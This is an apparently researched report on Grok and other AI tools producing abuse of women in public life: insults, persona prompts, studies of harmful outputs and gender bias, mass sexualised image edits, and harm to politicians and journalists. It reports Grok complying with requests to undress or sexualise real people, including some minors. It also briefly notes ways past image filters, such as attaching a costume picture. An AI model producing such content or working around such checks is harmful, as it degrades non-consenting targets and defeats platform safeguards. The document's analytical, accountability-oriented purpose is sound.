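### Rudeness as a product feature

In July xAI called Grok's behaviour a fault, but it had also made Grok rude on purpose. Earlier in 2025 it gave paying subscribers a Grok 3 voice mode with several personalities. One of them, "unhinged", yells at users and insults them, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*. Others offered explicit role-play or conspiracy theories, and one was an "unlicensed therapist". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* describes the feature as a direct contrast to the approach of xAI's competitors.

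404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed the instructions behind several of its personas. The prompt for a conspiracy theorist told the model to say extremely crazy things and to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions. A similar instruction in a rude persona would encourage the model to offer a second insult, much as Grok did in the Keller-Sutter exchange. However, nothing shows that the Swiss user had selected a persona.

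Musk has promoted Grok's unhinged mode as holiday entertainment, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* explains that it permits explicit language and direct insults or roasts. The product labels the mode 18+, which warns users what they will hear, and someone who switches it on to be insulted has agreed to the joke. But the label does not protect a third person whom the user asks Grok to insult. A company that wants to sell comic abuse without letting users prompt abuse of unwilling targets needs a rule about whom the character may attack.

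These modes are another reason a single refusal rate for "Grok" may mean little. In the unhinged mode, insulting the user is intended behavior. There is no evidence that the voice mode produced the posts of July 2025 or March 2026.

### What models write when safeguards fail

A chatbot that rarely complies may still write something vile when it does. *HarmProfile* (Ma and colleagues, August 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models in 13 families and sorted them into 15 categories, one of which covers harassment and defamation. Every model produced harmful content in all 15. The study did not test ordinary users' requests about public figures, so its results show what models can write, not how often they would refuse to roast a minister.

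The harmfulness score averages two measures:

*H* = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × *W*

*S* comes from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores the harmfulness of a text from 0 to 1. *W* is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated a model's output as more harmful than another's. For each model and category, it compared ten outputs with those of three other models. Overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

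The two measures correlated only moderately (0.41), so a different weighting could change the ranking. A bigger problem for abuse of public figures is that the instructions for the pairwise comparison defined the more harmful reply as the one with more actionable dangerous information. That definition makes sense for weapons or fraud, but a degrading sexual insult contains little actionable information, so a model could produce very humiliating insults about a politician and still score low for harm.

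More capable models tended to score higher for harmfulness, but the relation was not statistically significant (*r* = 0.35, *p* = 0.149). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The reported figures imply that roughly 18 models were included, and with so few, the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the two smallest models scored 0.45 and 0.40 and the three larger ones between 0.61 and 0.66, so size seemed to matter there, though scores did not rise steadily with it. Larger models may score higher simply because they write more specific and coherent text of every kind.

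The results cover harassment and defamation less fully than the category's name suggests. Ma and colleagues tested all 23 models on harassment and chart the results by model, but the individual scores they discuss concern other subjects. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, scored 0.87 on helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 on reproducing copyrighted text. The *HarmProfile* dataset includes defamation only in its larger set of 57 subcategories, on which the researchers tested nine models, not including Grok. For those nine, the study gives average StrongREJECT scores across all the subcategories, from 0.61 for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These averages don't show which model is most likely to produce defamatory claims, such as a false report that a finance minister committed a crime.

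Ma and colleagues compared the distinctive words in each model's harassment. Grok's contained more explicit sexualised and slur-like insults, while Google's Gemma, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM leaned towards general degradation and comparisons with rubbish. The user in the Keller-Sutter exchange asked for sexism outright, so that exchange does not show whether Grok would produce it without such a request. If Grok tends towards sexual language whenever it harasses someone, a user who asks only for something nasty about a woman may get misogynistic abuse anyway. However, Ma and colleagues' comparison rests on word counts and does not separate male from female targets.

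Still, when the researchers grouped about 1,800 harassment outputs by theme, only about 8% fell under appearance, the body and sexualised harassment. About a quarter attacked people for their identity, a theme that could include sexism. These shares describe what the models wrote in the study and may differ greatly from what users of X request.

The sample also contains no model from Anthropic, and its only OpenAI and Google models are small or openly available ones. Ma and colleagues warn that other methods of collecting outputs could give different results and that developers may have updated the models since.

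### Whether chatbots treat women and men differently

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sent chatbots matched requests for abuse of women and men in public life and compared the replies. It is therefore unknown whether chatbots are more likely to produce a sexual insult about, for example, a female finance minister than a male one when given the same request. Related studies give some clues, and several had unexpected results.

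Models often seem more protective of women. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested requests for jokes told by a speaker of one identity about people of another. Models refused more often when a man was to joke about women than when a woman was to joke about men. In the study of moral judgements, six of the ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, rated abuse of a man as more acceptable than abuse of a woman. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compared responses to conflicts that differed only in the gender of the person at fault, and found that models described men in more punitive terms. The gap persisted at every model size, and later training to follow instructions often widened it.

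None of these studies used named politicians, and a model that condemns violence against women in a moral dilemma may still write a sexist roast. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) did use real public figures, testing models on the speeches and votes of members of the European Parliament. It found that the models often misidentified women as men and predicted women's votes less accurately. This shows that a politician's gender can affect a model's output, but the tasks did not involve insults.

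Refusal rates alone would not show whether AI systems treat men and women alike, because the content of the abuse can differ even when the amount does not. Research has found this difference in abuse written by people. A study of more than 23 million posts on X addressed to politicians in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States found that men and women received similar numbers of attacks, according to Euronews (2025). Men tended to receive general insults, while women were more likely to face attacks on their identity. Newcastle University (2025), whose researcher Maarja Lühiste led the study, reports that prominent American politicians of both sexes were more likely to receive uncivil posts, whereas women in the European sample received them whether or not they were prominent.

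A model that learned from such posts could reproduce the same pattern. The chance that a request leads to gendered abuse is

P(gendered abuse) = P(comply) × P(gendered | comply)

where the last term is the share of abusive replies that attack the target's gender. Suppose a chatbot complies with 30% of requests to insult female ministers and 40% of those about male ministers. It looks more protective of women. But if half of its insults to women are sexist and only 5% of its insults to men attack them as men, a request about a woman produces gendered abuse 15% of the time and a request about a man 2% of the time.

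A useful test would record how often a chatbot complies and what it then writes. It would pair women and men with similar offices, fame and politics, since a well-known target may attract more hostile source material than an obscure one. Testers would need to run each request many times and record the model version and system prompt, and raters would need to judge the replies with names and pronouns removed. Developers could run such a test on their own systems before release, but outside researchers would have to repeat it on the public reply bot.

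## How image tools are used to sexualise women in public life

The evidence on gender differences is much clearer for images than for text, where it is still largely unknown whether chatbots write different insults about women and men. In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud examined pictures that Grok posted on X in late December 2025. Of those showing people in underwear, swimwear or similarly little clothing, 81% showed women. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou found that women were 80.9% of the targets of sexualised edits in February and March 2026.

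### How an edit works

Suppose a user uploads a press photograph of Marta Quill, a fictional finance minister, and types a sentence asking for different clothes. The software converts the photo and the sentence into numbers, and the model generates a new picture from both. Many image models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, gradually producing a picture that fits the request and the photo. Another attempt starts from different noise and gives a different picture, so a user who dislikes the first result can try again.

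Editing models learn to change what the request mentions and leave the rest alone. If the request is about clothes, Quill's face stays recognisable and the model generates new clothes, or a body where the clothes were. The model has no information about what she looks like undressed, so it generates a plausible body based on the pictures it was trained on and joins it to her real face.

As with text, classifiers can check the request or the finished picture. A check on the request may miss a sexual edit if the user attaches a picture of a costume and asks the model to transfer it, because the words alone are harmless.

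Public figures are easy targets for such edits. A user can quickly find a sharp picture of a minister's face among her office's portraits and the many more photos taken by the press. For very famous people, the user may not need a photo, because the model has learned the face from its training data. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, tried the "spicy" setting of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. It produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on the first attempt, although Weatherbed had not asked for nudity, according to RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. Viewers also recognise a famous target immediately, without the name or caption that strangers would need to identify a private person.

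### Why a nudity filter misses much of the abuse

A nudity filter is a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows genitals, bare breasts or a sex act. It correctly lets an ordinary beach photo through. It will probably also let through a picture of Quill in a bikini at the despatch box, made from a photo in which she wore a suit. The abuse lies in how the original photo was changed, which the filter can't detect because it checks only the altered picture.

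Fontana and colleagues studied 1,526 conversations on X in which a user explicitly asked Grok for a sexualised picture of a person and Grok supplied it. About 42% of the requests involved removing clothes or baring more skin. More than half asked for a sexualised outfit, a quarter for props or effects such as wetness, a fifth for a different pose or camera angle, and a tenth for larger body parts. Three quarters combined at least two types of change. These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels from summaries of the conversations. Even so, a filter that detected only nudity would have missed many of the pictures.

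Some of the cruellest edits involve little or no nudity. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, which also published Bouchaud's study, gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The result might look like an ordinary portrait, and only someone who knew how she normally dresses would recognise the abuse.

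People also disagree about what counts as a sexualised image of a real person. In the *Bunny Suit* study, three of the Delft researchers labelled the same 200 conversations for whether Grok had complied with a sexualising request. Their agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed partly over whether a picture was intimate and partly over whether it showed a real person.

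### From the Taylor Swift images to Grok

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift spread on the forum 4chan and on X. The research firm Graphika traced them to a 4chan community. Members of a Telegram group had also discussed how to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's image tools. One post reached more than 47 million views before X removed it. Microsoft changed its Designer image tool to prevent similar misuse, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days.

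Each company could address only part of the problem. Microsoft's change made new images harder to produce with its tool but did not affect copies already in circulation. X's search block made both the images and harmless posts about the musician harder to find.

Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier process in which an abuser normally had to find a capable tool, obtain a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. Grok's account on X removed most of that work. The photo is often already in the thread, the user tags the bot underneath, and the bot replies in a public post. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning @grok were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. If a woman politician posts a photo from a school visit, users can therefore have Grok edit it and publish the result under her own post.

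By May 2025, users were asking Grok to put women in bikinis or lingerie. In August, xAI introduced Spicy Mode, which allowed adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. According to AI Forensics, requests for Grok's public account to undress people increased through December. Late that month, X launched a new image-editing feature.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. The post probably introduced the feature to people who had not heard of it, although the trend was already growing and might have spread widely without him.

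### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). In the sample, 12,995 images, or 65%, were sexualised, and in 101 of them the person was probably a child (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). If the same proportions hold for all the images Grok posted in that period, about three million were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show minors.

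The sample size determines how far chance could have distorted these figures. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a proportion of 65% in a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for minors is less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

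Classification errors could affect the estimate more than sampling error. If the CCDH's system overcounted sexualised images by 5%, the total would be about 150,000 too high, five times the sampling margin. The definition of a sexualised image matters most. According to Conger and colleagues, the CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimsuits, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include a swimsuit picture that a woman asked Grok to make of herself. The CCDH's report did not give the number of images that lacked consent, as the news agency AFP noted in an article carried by SpaceDaily. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual ones is lower by an unknown amount.

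The CCDH campaigns against the kind of content it counts, and Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, though a court dismissed the case. A separate count by The New York Times is therefore valuable. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all Grok's images from the period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. Bouchaud's figures imply a similar share, 43%, for the preceding week, since 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of those showed women.

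Other counts vary more. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot (2026). A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian. In some of the posts, users coached one another on what to ask for. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the day the surge began, whereas the CCDH's total averages 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed that day.

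| Count | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images with people in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images with people in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
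| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations where a user asked Grok to sexualise someone and it complied | About 3% of conversations with a Grok image |

Even the lowest total for January is very large by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to the research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok's account posted far more sexualised images than that on an average day, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because a video usually takes more work than a still image.

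### How many of the targets were public figures

Public figures were a minority of the people Grok depicted, though a substantial one in some samples. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in 6% of all the images, sexualised or not. They included more than 350 people, about a third of them political figures, such as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Those who appeared most often were men, including Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many women in public life Grok sexualised.

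The *Bunny Suit* study looked only at confirmed sexual requests. Celebrities made up 23.9% of the targets and politicians 5.3%. Another 25.1% were content creators, some of whom are widely known, and 22.7% were private individuals. The AI model that assigned these roles was right in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. Most of its errors involved private individuals, content creators and a category for everyone else, so the figures for celebrities and politicians may be more reliable than the overall accuracy suggests.

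Women politicians were probably a smaller share than the 4% or so obtained by multiplying the 5.3% by the 80.9% of targets who appeared to be women. Trump was the third most frequent named target, after the singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney, and other frequent political targets came from Saudi Arabia, Israel and North Korea, all countries led by men. Because there were millions of images, even a small share could mean thousands.

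The CCDH identified Kamala Harris, the former American vice-president, in its sample, along with Swift, Eilish and other performers, according to heise online's *Analyses*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also names Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. The British Labour MP Jess Asato, who had campaigned against AI pornography, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

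Some of this abuse comes from openly political groups. According to the civil rights organisation SPLC, chapters of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, had shared AI images of women politicians for years, most often of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Grok made it easier for people with the same aims to produce such images.

### What X and xAI changed

On 9 January 2026 (8 January according to The New York Times), X limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. According to AI Forensics, verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually 100%. The group complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A paywall discourages casual users and leaves a payment record that could help identify an abuser. But this one did not block any type of picture, and people who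 did not pay could still use a separate editing button on X or go to Grok's app and website.

On 14 January, X announced content restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The @grok account was to stop producing pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing for all users, including paying ones. X also promised to block such images where they are illegal, according to PBS.

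These measures had a visible effect on the public account. Using the same criterion before and after, AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the announcement on the 14th, so the company had probably already begun to tighten the system. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which would be expected if the safeguard targeted a few types of garment.

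After X restricted Grok's reply bot, Grok's app and website remained much more permissive. The Guardian's *X still allowing users to post sexualised images generated by Grok AI* reported that Grok Imagine still produced images undressing senior female politicians, and that users could post them on X.

Reuters ran the most detailed test, which appeared in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. A gap this large between such small batches would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. When Grok did not comply,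 it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others it gave no response, an error message or a picture of somebody else.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so their test covered images that a nudity filter misses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so developers could evidently build a product that declined them with the technology of the time. However, the photos showed journalists rather than ministers, and a chatbot might refuse more often when it recognises the face.

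In late February the public account was still producing some of this material. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In about 50,000 of them, Grok had generated an image the researchers could examine. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3% of the conversations with an image. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so consent was possible. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share exceeded 6%. The restrictions therefore did not stop all such images, but the study has no comparable figure from before they were introduced, so it cannot show how much difference they made.

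The confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced a fifth of the cases. Suspending those nine would have prevented many of the cases in the sample, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

Later checks still found gaps in Grok's safeguards. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported a test in which they did not protect men. In March xAI limited Grok Imagine to subscribers, and in April X said it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes or undressing real people with its tools. Two months later, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported sexualised images and videos of celebrities and of Ocasio-Cortez on Grok's website, which became unavailable after WIRED asked about them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting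 Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that, in the same investigation, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the magazine's requests, while Gemini gave mixed results. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X was still breaking the country's privacy law.

In November 2026, after two American states sued over the images, X said it had designed Grok Imagine's protections to refuse every request for "explicit images" of minors or real people. In the same statement, quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X blamed users for working "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe some of the people who made sexual images of children with Grok Imagine, the statement's main subject, but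 it does not fit the mass requests to the @grok account around New Year, for which AI Forensics found that simple, direct wording worked. The word "explicit" also may not cover the swimwear, fetish costumes and humiliating poses that made up so much of the abuse.

Even perfect restrictions on Grok would not rid X of sexualised images. Marsh's article *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes posts on the network that advertise other tools for digitally undressing neighbours and acquaintances.

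### How images differ from text

Sexualised pictures and written insults can both degrade a politician, but pictures need no translation. Someone who does not read German would have needed one to understand the Keller-Sutter post. Hardly anyone would have taken the post's insults for a report of something she had done, but if a picture of her had looked real, some viewers might have believed that she had posed for it. The picture would then have worked like a false statement of fact. A label or a denial can correct that belief, but people who know that a picture is fake still see her face on an undressed body. Text is better suited to a detailed lie, such as a claim that Quill took a particular bank's money on a particular date, which a single image can hardly express.

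A text classifier can process the whole insult, often including the target's name, though slang and nicknames can defeat it. An image classifier has to judge whether the person is real and whether the picture sexualises her, and the picture doesn't show whether she agreed. However, platforms can often recognise copies of a known image by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a picture, and it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file, so pictures with nearly identical hashes are probably copies. According to AI Forensics, X says that it uses hashes from StopNCII.org, a service for victims of intimate image abuse. But Grok can make a new edit of the same photo in seconds, and the edited version can have a quite different hash. Matching is less useful for text because anyone can reword an insult.

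On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X, according to Engadget. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could sometimes still open it. Written abuse can also outlast its post, because readers take screenshots. Filters will miss the insult in a screenshot unless the platform extracts text from images.

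## What the abuse does to women in public life

Elect Her's *Women politics and AI* recounts that an AI-generated pornographic image of Gráinne Seoige, a candidate in Galway West, circulated on WhatsApp during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign. Because WhatsApp messages are private, a candidate cannot search for a fake picture and report it as she could on an open network. She also cannot see how many voters have received it or reply to those who believe it.

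The harm from such abuse tends to build up in stages. The target sees it or hears about it, and other people repeat it. She then spends time and money on reporting the abuse, security or lawyers, and may speak less in public or leave her job. Other women who see how she is treated may decide against a public career. Evidence exists for each stage, but most of it concerns online abuse in general, and it is much harder to establish how much AI has added.

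### How the abuse reaches its target

A politician's staff often see the abuse before she does. They handle the emails, letters and social media, as Bergia and Weinberg (2026) point out in *When the public turns hostile*, a study for the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. An assistant to Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, might find a degrading post about her and have to decide whether to tell her. If the assistant keeps quiet, Quill may first hear of it from a reporter.

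Some material exists for months without the target or her staff knowing. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) describes "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to an app that undresses people in pictures. Such a page may contain no sexual images, but a visitor can make one in a few clicks. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) identified 22 members of the European Parliament on pages like these. It also found that Google searches for ten members still returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier. The pictures were gone from the site, but the search results still linked the politicians' names to pornography.

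### The "Tipping point" survey

The best-known figures on harm to women in public life come from one survey, which UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned in 2025. Results appeared in two briefs that share the title *Tipping point*, the first in December 2025 (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) and the second in April 2026 (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Both are based on the answers of 641 women in 119 countries who work as human rights defenders, activists, journalists or other public communicators. Most questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

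| What the women reported | Group | Share | Women who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | All | 69.9% | 641 |
| Online violence that involved AI | All | 23.8% | 558 |
| Online violence that involved AI | Journalists | 19.4% | 314 |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | All | 6% | Not given |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | Journalists | 4.5% | 353 |
| Self-censorship on social media | All | 41% | Not given |
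| Self-censorship on social media | Journalists | 45.3% | 351 |
| Offline abuse connected with online violence | All | 40.9% | 633 |
| Offline abuse connected with online violence | Journalists | 41.6% | 353 |

Several of these categories are broader than they sound. "Online violence" includes insults and unwanted sexual messages as well as threats. "Offline abuse" includes verbal harassment as well as stalking and assault, and the women themselves judged whether it was connected to the online violence. The question about deepfakes also covered manipulated pictures, which can be made without AI.

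The figure for AI-assisted violence corresponds to about 133 women. Only about 448 women said they had experienced any online violence, so the 558 who answered the question about AI must include some who had not. If all 133 were among the 448, AI played a part in the abuse of roughly 30% of the women who had experienced online violence. But respondents answered to the best of their knowledge, and a woman who receives a typed insult usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

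The researchers recruited respondents through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners between August and November 2025. They approached people in the relevant professions instead of drawing names at random, and relied on recipients to pass the survey on. Posetti and colleagues state that the results are not generalisable. A woman who has suffered abuse has more reason to spend time on a survey about it. If the true share of women with some experience is *p*, and those women are *k* times as likely to respond as the others, the survey will find

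observed share = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If 50% of women in these professions had experienced abuse, and they were twice as likely as other women to answer the survey, the result would be 67%. Nobody knows how much more likely they really were to answer. They may even have been less likely, because women whom abuse has driven out of journalism may no longer be on the mailing lists. The 70% therefore describes the women who answered and is not an estimate for all women in these professions.

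The survey also collected answers from 210 men, but neither brief reports them, so the published results cannot show whether women fared worse than men. The survey was not designed to recruit politicians.

### Distress, security and the police

About 24% of 626 women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression in connection with online violence, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder. The women reported both the diagnoses and the connection themselves, but a diagnosis is a stricter measure than whether they found the abuse upsetting.

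Politicians report similar strain. Bergia and Weinberg review research on New Zealand's members of parliament, 62% of whom reported mental stress linked to harassment. Between the 2014 and 2022 surveys, the share who had increased security at home rose from 20% to 72%, and the share who went out less rose from 12% to 40%. The second survey had only 54 respondents, but changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

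Reporting abuse takes effort and often achieves little. About a quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had gone to the police, and 15% had taken legal action against an abuser, a platform or an employer. Of those who went to the police, only 10% said charges followed, and 27% said the police were reluctant or refused to investigate. An activist in France described compiling a thorough file on a harassment campaign so severe that a government minister also reported it to the prosecutor. The authorities dismissed the activist's complaint without investigating.

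Police can also add to the pressure to keep quiet. Among the women who reported abuse, 24% said that officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects in public. Many abusers wanted women to withdraw in these ways. Posetti told The Persistent, in *A New Movement Wants to Silence Women In Public Life*, that such treatment by the police makes women even less visible.

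In a 2025 survey, 22% of 348 women journalists had reported online violence to the police, up from 11% of 714 in a similar survey in 2020, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*. The increase may mean that the abuse got worse or that more women knew they could report it.

### Speaking less, leaving and staying out

Self-censorship on social media rose over the same period, from 30% of 714 women journalists to 45% of 351. Self-censorship can mean anything from dropping a joke to avoiding a subject for years. It was less common at work, at 22% of journalists in 2025, but there it probably matters more to the public because it affects what journalists report.

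An environmental journalist in India described being called a traitor by right-wing groups online, an accusation repeated in thousands of WhatsApp messages. Local activists then confronted the journalist's relatives, and the journalist and others began to withdraw from investigative reporting. Another respondent, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 under what she called relentless pressure and was living on rice porridge when she answered the survey. These accounts are among the most serious in the two briefs, and neither mentions AI.

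Some politicians also consider withdrawing from parts of their work. The IPU gave members of parliament around the world a list of possible reactions, and 115 responded. Of these, 33 had considered avoiding public statements, 20 had considered not running for office and 19 had considered staying out of debates or votes on certain laws. Seven had considered changing a vote out of fear. These counts include men, and someone who considers leaving may well stay. Shultz and colleagues cite a similar finding by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, that 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely.

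Bergia and Weinberg note that threats make some politicians more determined to continue. Rochel (2026) reports in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that 119 members of the European Parliament pressed for stricter measures after researchers found 147 members of national parliaments depicted on deepfake sites.

The effect on women who have not yet entered public life is the hardest to measure, because surveys of politicians leave out women who decided not to stand. UN News (2026) reported only that public hostility "may discourage some women from running for office". Bergia and Weinberg cite research from 2024 suggesting that online intimidation, especially when it is sexist, can put women off pursuing political ambitions, but they call this an urgent subject for further study. They also cite a British finding that women are 50% less comfortable than men with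 political activity online. Abuse of other women is a plausible cause of that gap, but the finding does not show how much of the gap it explains.

### How women in parliament compare with men

In the IPU study, 76% of women and 68% of men surveyed in Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands reported violence from the public, online or offline. The gap is smaller than the debate about women in politics might suggest. If the 404 respondents were half women and half men, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Participation was also voluntary, which could exaggerate both rates.

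Whether women or men report more abuse depends on the kind of abuse. In Argentina, 82% of women and 70% of men reported online violence, but more men than women reported violence offline (35% and 27%), though the offline gap could easily be due to chance. In Benin, men reported more threats, hacking and fake news, while women reported somewhat more sexualised abuse. In the worldwide survey, men reported more of most types of online abuse, but nearly all the reports of sexual harassment and sexual images came from women. Bergia and Weinberg conclude in the same study that women report much higher rates overall, which does not fit those results. Only 115 of the 3,390 people invited to the worldwide survey responded, so it cannot establish whether women or men report more abuse overall.

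These results agree with the research on X posts, which found similar amounts of abuse for both sexes but more attacks on women's identity. They also agree with a 2018 study of 180 British members of parliament, which Bergia and Weinberg cite. Women in that study reported less abuse on social media than men, but significantly more sexual and racial abuse.

Insults were by far the most common online abuse in the IPU surveys, and sexual images were rare. In Argentina, 114 of 159 respondents had received insults in the past year and only one reported the circulation of sexual images. The Argentine survey ended in January 2025, before Grok made such images easy to produce in public.

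Women in parliament also face harassment from colleagues, which involves neither chatbots nor the public. In the IPU's (2025) study of women parliamentarians in Asia and the Pacific, 60% reported online gender-based violence, and 85% of the online attacks came from the public. But more than half of the incidents of sexual harassment took place on parliamentary premises, and the harassers were male colleagues.

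### Deepfakes of legislators

Women are far more likely than men to be targets of sexual deepfakes. Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity "leaks" or intrusive candid pictures. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, which is 7.3% of the women (Saliou 2026, *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*) and about 0.2% of the men. After adjustment for age, seniority, politics and other factors, the odds for women were 33 times those for men. Because the search linked only nine men to such material, the exact figure is unreliable, with a rough uncertainty range of about 17 to 65 times, but the gap is certainly large.

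The choice of websites may have widened it somewhat, because the list included sites that specialise in candid pictures of women. Shared names may also have caused errors. When Shultz ran the same search on 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers, so the result depends on how reliably the audit excluded such matches among the politicians. But Google finds only pages it has indexed, so the search would have missed an image that circulated on WhatsApp, like the one of Seoige.

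The number of women "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography is also much higher than the number found in actual pictures. In the later audit, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and counted 46 women, about one in six, and four men as depicted or associated. Only eight members, all of them women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time, or about 3% of the women. The other 42 members appeared on gateway pages, in requests for images, or in search results whose content had disappeared or perhaps never existed. A gateway page puts a woman at risk and may distress her, but it does not harm her in the same way as a pornographic picture with her face.

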